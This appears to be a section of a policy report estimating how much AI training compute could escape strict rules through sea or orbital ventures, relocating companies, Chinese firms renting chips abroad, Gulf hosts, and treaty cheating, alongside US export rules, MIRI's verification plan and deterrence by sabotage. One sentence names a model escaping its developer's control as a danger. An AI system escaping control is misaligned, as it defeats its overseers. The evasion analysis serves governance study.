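The best-documented venture at sea is Panthalassa, the Oregon company that wants to run AI chips on wave-powered buoys. In May 2026, Panthalassa announced a $140 million funding round led by the investor Peter Thiel (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). Other backers include the venture capitalist John Doerr, the investment firms of Marc Benioff and Max Levchin, and the server maker Supermicro (Chowdhry, 2026, *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million Series B To Power AI Computing At Sea*).

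Panthalassa has since raised another $250 million. If it spent all $390 million on chips at the Abilene price, it could buy about 12,600 H100-equivalents, enough for 4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days in a well-connected cluster. But much of the money from the May round is for a pilot factory, the buoys are meant for inference, and Panthalassa has no documented AI capacity at sea yet.

### A secret personal project

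There is no documented case of a billionaire secretly training a large AI model. A billionaire could easily pay for a small project, since even the scattered network that reaches 10^25 FLOP in Rahman's simulator costs only $31 million. Many companies and universities could afford this too, so a billionaire's main advantages would be privacy and the ability to buy chips before a ban without asking a board or a bank.

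A secret cluster for 10^27 FLOP would be much harder to build. To raise $10 billion, most owners would have to sell shares or borrow against them. American law requires company insiders to report share sales within two business days, and a loan of that size would involve several banks. The project would also need a very large chip order that nobody noticed, a site drawing hundreds of megawatts, and engineers who all kept quiet.

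### What these ventures could reach by 2030

The table compares the kinds of venture on the same questions and gives a rough range for each in 2030. The compute figures assume chips with two to four times the performance per watt of those at Abilene. For open sites on land, the range starts at about the size of the permanent power plant planned for Colossus 2. The upper end, 5 GW, would cost about $200 billion, so a founder would need a large company's money. For secret sites, the range runs from a container to a 10 MW site, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect.

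| | On land, openly | On the high seas | In orbit | On land, secretly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Bought from major suppliers | Bought from major suppliers | Bought from major suppliers | Bought before a ban, or smuggled |
| Electricity | Grid or gas | Waves or ship's generators | Solar panels | Grid or generators |
| Main jurisdiction | Host state | Flag state | State of registry | Host state |
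| Staff | Large, known workforce | Crew, or engineers on shore | Engineers on the ground | A few trusted people |
| Money | Shareholders and customers | Venture investors | Shareholders and customers | The owner |
| Secrecy | None | Difficult | Hardware visible, use hidden | Essential |
| Protection from an order to stop | Government's need for its services | A flag state that resists pressure | Government's need for its services | None once found |
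| Power in 2030 | 1–5 GW | 1–50 MW | 1–500 MW | 0.1–10 MW |
| Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | 9×10^27 to 9×10^28 | 9×10^24 to 9×10^26 | 5×10^24 to 1.4×10^27 | 9×10^23 to 1.7×10^26 |

Only an open site on land could reach even 1.6×10^28 FLOP, the low estimate for a frontier run at the end of 2030, and the host country's government would know where it was.

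## AI companies that move to escape strict rules

Chinese AI companies already do much of their training abroad. US export controls restrict their purchases of the best chips, so they rent perhaps a million H100-equivalents in other countries' data centers. They do this to get around limits on hardware, not to avoid AI safety rules. No leading laboratory seems to have left a country because of AI rules, and if one did, many of that country's laws would still apply to it.

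### What a move changes

A company that dislikes a government's AI rules can move its headquarters and staff, move only its training, or stop selling in that government's market. Each choice leaves the company subject to different laws.

| Move | Rules it may escape | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and staff go abroad | Those that depend on where the company is based | Rules of every market where it sells, export rules on its chips, the old home state's power over citizens and remaining assets |
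| Only the training goes abroad | Those that depend on where the chips are | Home-state rules that cover conduct abroad, the host state's law, export rules on the chips |
| The product stays out of one market | Those on products sold there | Everything at home and at the training site |

How much a company gains by moving depends on how legislators wrote the rule. A law can even apply to individual engineers who work abroad. Since 2022, US export rules have required American citizens and residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese chip factories, wherever they do the work. A ban on large training runs could include a similar clause.

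### Chinese companies in foreign data centers

Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives and rented Nvidia servers there.

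Many Chinese companies now train models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are good enough, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese business news article from August 2026. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data center capacity grew from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW, including capacity for customers from outside China.

The largest reported deals are big enough for serious training:

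- Tencent is renting 100,000 AI chips from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years, according to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. Neither company has disclosed the type of chip.
- Tencent will also use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says ByteDance is another customer.
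- ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thinks their biggest joint cluster in Southeast Asia may reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. At roughly 2.5 H100s each, that would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

If Tencent's Oracle chips perform like H100s and sit in one well-connected cluster, they could do 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4. The lease works out at only $1.60 per chip per hour, so the chips may not be the newest. Even so, the lease is about as large as one of China's biggest AI data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts Huawei's Horinger site at about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

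If it reaches its forecast size, the ByteDance cluster could do about 2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, within the likely range for a frontier training run in late 2026. But ByteDance may use many of the chips for inference.

In the best-known allegation about a particular model, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on July 22, 2026, that the Chinese startup Moonshot had trained Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on a GB300 cluster in Thailand to get around export controls. 华尔街见闻 does not give the cluster's size. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded the next day by crediting China's AI progress partly to technological self-reliance.

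Estimates of the total are rough. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that puts China's remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would be a little over a fifth of all the compute available to China. The study's forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it was published before the United States tightened its rules in November.

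A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also arrived at about 1 million. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers. Satellite images can reveal a data center in Johor but not who is training on its chips.

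### How the United States tried to close the gap

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company could still break the law by hiding behind a shell company, by shipping the chips to China, or, if it was on a US blacklist, by renting restricted compute without a license.

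In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access to chips like a chip export, but the bill was still pending in the Senate in August. A milder bill from June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

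In May, Tan (2026) predicted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it wanted to keep frontier AI from China. After Kimi K3 appeared, BIS began to map how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By early November, Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese (Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Chinese companies were meanwhile hurrying to reserve foreign capacity, three unnamed people told Reuters (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*).

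A BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Existing data centers with such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

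"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be about 20 times the US rule's threshold. But 750 H100s could still pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest treaty draft, in 39 days. Because the rule is designed for large-scale training, it would do little to enforce such a treaty.

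Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centers linked to work as one. The rule also covers a site that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The law firm says some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American. So Oracle can still ship chips to its own sites there if it meets the reporting requirements, but it apparently needs a license to rent large numbers of them to Tencent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

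BIS can regulate a Malaysian data center because the chips contain American technology and the owner will want more of them. This approach depends on controlling the supply of chips, so few other governments could copy it, and it wouldn't work against a company using Huawei's chips. It is too early to say how well the rule works, because BIS decides on licenses case by case and could approve many of the existing leases. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips, as a suspected seller of remote access. Customers of such a company may be hard to identify.

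### Threats to leave over AI rules

The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign the code but continued to do business in Europe.

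Companies have more often kept a product out of Europe for a while. Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU, where it arrived two months later after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. Since 2024, Meta's licenses for some of its Llama models have excluded developers based in the EU. These decisions had more to do with privacy law than with the AI Act, and they had no effect on where anyone trained the models.

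American companies have made similar threats about state laws. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, answered that moving would not help, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California. Warnings about leaving may have helped to weaken the law, at less expense to the companies than moving.

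Some Chinese startups have moved to Singapore. The best-known is Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters there in 2025, apparently to get easier access to American investors and technology. Despite the move, when Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

The new US rule gives Chinese companies another reason to consider relocating, since it applies based on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Opening a subsidiary in Singapore would not help. Moving the parent company might, but BIS also expects data centers to check for Chinese ownership and control, and Singapore is one of the five countries that now need licenses.

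### Rules that follow the market

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, no matter where the company is based or where it trained the model. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules on these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept selling to Europeans would therefore gain very little.

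The EU AI Act's influence over a company abroad depends on the company wanting European customers. The Act generally doesn't apply to a model that nobody offers or uses in the EU, and it largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A laboratory could train a dangerous model abroad, use it only for its own research, and sell Europeans a smaller one. The European Commission would have little power over the larger model even if it knew about the training run.

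Market rules therefore work much better against harms that reach people through products than against dangers that begin in training, such as a model escaping its developer's control or someone stealing it before release.

### What Bitcoin miners did after China's ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a rare measured case of a government expelling an entire computing industry. Miners run specialized machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and anyone can estimate the machines' combined speed from the public record of Bitcoin transactions. Their location is harder to establish, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates it from the internet addresses of miners in cooperating mining pools.

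China had as much as 75% of the world's Bitcoin mining power in 2019 and 44% in May 2021, when the government began its crackdown. By July its measured share was zero. The network's total computing power fell by more than half between May and July, then recovered fully by December. The United States doubled its share to 35% by the end of August. Kazakhstan had 18%, but its grid couldn't supply so many miners, and the country cut them off during power shortages the following winter.

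China's measured share of mining jumped back to 22% in September 2021 and was still 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had stayed in China and disguised their location. At the efficiency of the machines then in use, the hidden miners would have drawn roughly 1 to 2 GW. Chinese officials probably knew about and tolerated some of them.

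An AI company could not move as easily as cryptocurrency miners. A mining site can be a shed or a shipping container with fans and a cheap power supply. Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so an owner can split them among hundreds of places, whereas the chips that train a frontier model need fast links to each other. Miners could also buy and ship their machines freely, while an AI company may need an American license to send chips to a new host country.

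The hidden miners are a better guide to small AI clusters than to frontier training. Their case suggests that even a powerful government may miss or ignore a large amount of computing if its owners spread it thinly. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would face a similar problem.

### Fast power matters more than lenient rules

A relocating company would need power for its chips, and places differ more in how fast they can supply it than in most other costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, modeled a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million.

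The time from project approval to running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early land permits and planning, and individual projects vary a lot.

These results suggest that companies will go wherever they can build quickly, whether the AI rules there are strict or lenient. Rules that delay building might therefore drive them away. If the Carnegie estimate scales with size, a license that took a year to obtain could cost a 1 GW site over $5 billion, even if the regulator always approved it in the end. Having to publish a safety plan costs almost nothing by comparison.

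For now, speed is mostly a reason to stay in the United States. In the model, only the Emirates build faster, by two months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a six-month war-related delay, with higher construction and insurance costs, would put the Emirates slightly behind the United States. But a one-year delay in the United States would drop it to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

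### How far a relocating laboratory could get

A leading AI company would start with more of what it needs than any other private actor. It has money, a working training recipe and engineers, who wouldn't have to relocate if only the training moved. Its weak point is its chip supply. If the United States imposed the strict rules, the government could also refuse export licenses for the company's new site and cut off replacement chips. If the rules came from the EU or a single US state, the company could move somewhere it can buy chips freely, if it gave up the market whose rules it wouldn't follow.

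A company that moves might struggle to find a large enough data center with space available. A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 230 MW with newer chips, preferably at one site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count about 15 GW of data center capacity in the Asia-Pacific region outside China, and 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But the facilities in their global database average under 20 MW, and most already have tenants.

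The host's grid operator could cut off the power, and the host government could order the company to stop. A whole company would find it nearly impossible to move secretly because its departure would be widely reported, though a company that only rented chips through intermediaries might hide its identity for a while. The company's best protection would be a host that valued its presence. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which show how much a host can offer and how much it needs American approval.

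The estimates below count from December 2026 and assume that the governments controlling the chips don't object. The first row uses the Tencent and ByteDance clusters as its limits. The second assumes that one company could use the whole planned Stargate site in the Emirates. The third uses Carnegie's construction times and assumes chips with one to four times the performance per watt of those at Abilene.

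| Route | Earliest start | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent an existing cluster abroad | Within months, if one is free | 100,000–600,000 | 3.5×10^26 to 2×10^27 |
| Take over Stargate in the Emirates | Early 2028 | 2 million | 7×10^27 |
| Build a new 1 GW site | Late 2028 to mid-2030 | 1.25–5 million | 4×10^27 to 1.7×10^28 |

If frontier training compute only doubles each year from 10^27 FLOP, a frontier run will take about 4×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028 and 1.1×10^28 in mid-2030. A relocated laboratory with a gigawatt of power could keep up. If the recent fivefold annual growth continued, the laboratory would need many times more power, and a company that had spent two years moving would probably have fallen well behind.

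## States that host training in breach of a treaty or outside it

A developer that leaves a country with strict rules needs another government to accept it. A state can offer legal permission, an electricity grid and, if necessary, armed forces, but few states control a supply of AI chips. Only the United States and China have enough chips of their own to continue a frontier training run that the rest of the world opposed. Many other states could host a run large enough to break a strict treaty.

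### Four kinds of host

A state could join a treaty and train in secret, or stay out and train openly and legally under its own law. A small state could sell foreign developers permission to train there, much as open registries sell shipowners the right to fly their flags. An isolated state already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, has little trade left to lose.

These hosts would start with very different resources. China makes chips and has plenty of electricity and experienced laboratories such as DeepSeek. The Gulf states have money and energy but import their chips and many of their specialists. Those resources can still be enough to exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8×10^24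 FLOP. The institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon.

A small state that sold permission to train frontier AI would supply land, power and a lenient law, and the customer would bring the chips and engineers. No state seems to do this yet, which isn't surprising because no treaty currently forbids any training.

North Korea has skilled hackers but no known large AI cluster. South Korean estimates put its electricity generation at about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of just under 3 GW. A 10 MW cluster would use well under 1% of that. A 230 MW cluster of newer chips, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days, would use about 8%. Money may be less of a problem. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would pay for about 24,000 H100-equivalents at twice the price per chip of OpenAI's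 Abilene site, to allow for smugglers' margins. Getting that many chips into the country would be much harder, and would probably require China to ignore the smuggling.

### Computing capacity in the United States and China

No public register lists AI chips by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in early 2025, and China 15%. If the same shares applied to the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents that probably exist now, the United States would have about 45 million and China about 9 million.

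The Chinese figure looks too high. The Institute for Progress estimates that the million or so H100-equivalents Chinese companies rent abroad are a little over a fifth of China's compute. That would leave only 3.5 to 4 million in China, or about 6% of the world's total.

The largest Chinese sites are also far smaller than the largest American ones. Cottier infers from satellite images and chip sales that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it would be closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

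Horinger would need about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, whereas Colossus 2 would need less than three weeks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Per H100-equivalent, both figures are about two and a half times Abilene's. China can probably supply the extra power, since Yew and Wen (2026) say in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap.

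Chinese chips can already support large-scale training. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those chips match the 910C, the cluster could do about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

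American chip sales could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei's production can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### What the Gulf states have built

The Gulf's largest project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster within a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed its operating compute as zero and estimated that the first 200 MW, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would start on December 1. That date is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest detailed satellite image was a year old and a similar data center in Ajman had run more than a year late. In late October, the Emirati developer, G42, was still describing the first 200 MW as forthcoming, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE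 Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The project may also lack its main customer. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 GW of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Its latest expansion with Nvidia covers 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That 84 MW would run about 105,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency.

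| Country | Chips in the country, late 2026 (H100-equivalents) | A leading site in operation | A site still planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 45 million | Colossus 2: 1.5 million | Shackelford County, Texas: 4.2 million in late 2028 |
| China | 3.5–4 million | Horinger: 81,000 | Horinger: 141,000 in early 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | No good estimate | Stargate UAE: none by November 18 | Stargate UAE: 2 million in early 2028 |
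| Saudi Arabia | No good estimate | No good estimate | Humain: more than 6 GW, no firm date |

The American plan warrants the same caution as the Gulf plans, because Epoch AI counted no working capacity in Shackelford County as of an April 2026 satellite image.

### The conditions on the Gulf's chips

The United States has required licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023, mainly because it feared that China would obtain them. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties with Chinese companies.

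In May 2025, the Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a draft allowance of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the Emirates. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (about 90,000 H100-equivalents) if they met strict security and reporting requirements. According to The Wall Street Journal, the Emirates eventually won the same access as European countries.

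These terms limit how fast a Gulf campus can grow. To reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, Stargate UAE would have to add almost 1.8 million in 13 months. If it received only G42's 100,000 chips a year, each chip would need to match about 16 H100s, more than six times the performance of a GB300. The project can meet the schedule only if American companies buy most of the chips or the government raises G42's allowance.

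The published conditions control who gets the chips and who uses them, but they don't limit the size of a training run. If Washington supported a run that a treaty banned, these conditions would not prevent it. If Washington opposed the run, it could stop new shipments and pressure American companies at the site, but it would have less power over chips that G42 already owned. The first 253,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 115 days.

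Electricity is a smaller obstacle because the first phase of the campus needs only 200 MW. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could need as much as a quarter of the electricity the country currently uses.

### Whether a treaty member could cheat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that inspectors could find a treaty member's secret project or deny it chips and expertise. They would locate most existing chips and count new ones at the factory. Auditors would work in former AI laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, and inspectors would check its code, so a secret project could not test new algorithms at scale on monitored chips. MIRI also guesses that frontier algorithms would improve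 at a third of the current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them.

MIRI's argument depends on leaders being frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections and to threaten anyone who refuses them. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint" and concedes that the political will doesn't exist today. If every leader believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, few would want to cheat. The difficult case is a government that signs under pressure but privately thinks it could control the technology. The other members' threats would have to deter that government, and they would have to sustain those threats for decades.

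A cheating member might also use chips that inspectors already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could get around technical checks on how chips are used, whether the checks are built into the chips or attached to them. Informants and interviews could be used sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

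China's own chip production makes it harder for inspectors to know how many chips to look for. By March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records to trace them. Still, China has few chips to spare. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide up to 840,000 H100-equivalents, but that would be nearly a quarter of the country's total, and their absence would be hard to explain.

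The United States could hide more chips than China, the country people usually have in mind when they raise this objection. One percent of U.S. chips would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But the United States would probably have more trouble than China keeping journalists and employees quiet.

MIRI's proposal is weakest on research, because most recent algorithmic innovations needed too few chips to fall under its monitoring. Watching 500 people would help only while humans lead the research, and MIRI acknowledges that widely available AI systems that can do research on their own would undermine many of its plans.

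### Whether a coalition could restrain states outside the treaty

To restrain states that refuse to join, MIRI would rely on a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud access. Members would export no AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders and would monitor their own clusters to stop outsiders from renting them. They would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Members would get access to supervised computing power, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services.

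Cutting off the supply of chips would probably work against a Gulf state or a small host, since neither can make its own. It would work much less well against China if China stayed out of the treaty. Huawei can't match Nvidia, but it wouldn't need to if the treaty had stopped everyone else from training larger models. About seven months of Huawei's output would be enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would be trying to restrain the country that has most of the world's chips.

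MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join the treaty. The Emirates may soon be one of them. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping chips in few countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty needs. The Gulf deals spread chips to more countries and so increase that number.

Small countries might not want to pay for monitoring their neighbors, and companies would lobby against rules that their foreign competitors escaped. MIRI also warns that members might leave the treaty and join the race if they doubted they could stop an outside project.

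A member that abandoned the treaty could train a dangerous model quickly. Scher and colleagues call the time between an open breach and a dangerous model the "breakout time", and they acknowledge that it will be short if chips still exist. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's draft would instead require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its clusters, but a state in a hurry would refuse.

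Better algorithms would slowly weaken the coalition's control. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for its lack of compute. A few years might be enough if algorithms kept improving at the recent pace, but that pace comes from thousands of researchers who compete with and learn from each other. An isolated state would take longer, though it would still benefit from anything others published or leaked.

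### Coercion after discovery

Iran's nuclear program shows that a government can hide a large project for years and that discovery may not end it. Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly began work on enriching uranium in about 1985. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz, and inspectors first visited it six months later. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for 18 years. Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sanctions and a cyberattack that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, until Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025.

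Enrichment takes years, so Iran's opponents had time to try one measure after another. A training run might finish in the six months it took inspectors to reach Natanz. Sanctions would probably work too slowly to stop it, and cutting off chip supplies would limit the next run more than the current one. MIRI's draft therefore allows members to escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

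#### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors think that, even without a treaty, states could deter each other from trying to gain a decisive lead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and would bomb data centers only as a last resort. The paper compares MAIM to Cold War nuclear deterrence and denies that it advocates attacks.

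*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of this kind may arise by default, but that it can be stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them.

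MAIM therefore offers little protection against a well-hidden project. Even if the project is visible, the threat works much better against some hosts than others. The United States could plausibly threaten to bomb a data center in a small country that has no nuclear weapons. Bombing one in China or North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons, could start a nuclear war. Both countries might still fear sabotage that left no clear evidence of who did it.

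#### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked commercial data centers in March 2026, at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. Amazon confirmed that drones had hit its facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain, causing structural damage and power cuts, and that firefighting had caused water damage. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, also reports permanent losses in both countries.

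The strikes put some of these cloud data centers out of action for longer than a 100-day training run would last, although nobody attacked them to stop one. Most Amazon customers recovered by using backups or copying data to other regions. An AI developer could similarly resume training from saved copies of a half-trained model if it had another cluster.

The attacks have made Gulf governments and companies more cautious. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emirates are now planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country. Some would be underground, with air defenses around them. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. A coalition would also find such a network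 harder to disable if the Emirates ever hosted forbidden training.

### How much each kind of host could train

The table applies the same questions to each host and gives rough ranges, assuming a ban began now. China's range runs from a small covert building to about the size of its largest known sites. The Gulf's range runs from the purchase approved for G42 in 2025 to the first phase of Stargate UAE, if that phase opens. The small state's range runs from a medium-sized smuggling scheme to Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. North Korea's lower figure is a guess, and its upper figure is what the proceeds of the Bybit theft could buy.

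| | Treaty member in secret (China) | Open non-member (Gulf state) | Small state selling permission | Isolated state (North Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Own production and old stock | American imports | Customer's own stock | Smuggled |
| Electricity | Ample | Ample | Varies, perhaps spare hydropower | Scarce |
| Who else has legal power | Treaty inspectors | The United States, over American companies | Customer's home state | Almost nobody |
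| Specialists | Many at home | Partly foreign | Brought by the customer | Few |
| Money | State budget | Oil wealth | Customer's fees | State budget and theft |
| Secrecy | Essential | None | Difficult | Useful while chips are arriving |
| Protection from an order to stop | Nuclear weapons and economic power | American support | Almost none | Nuclear weapons |
| H100-equivalents in one cluster | 10,000–100,000 | 90,000–250,000 | 1,600–100,000 | 1,000–24,000 |
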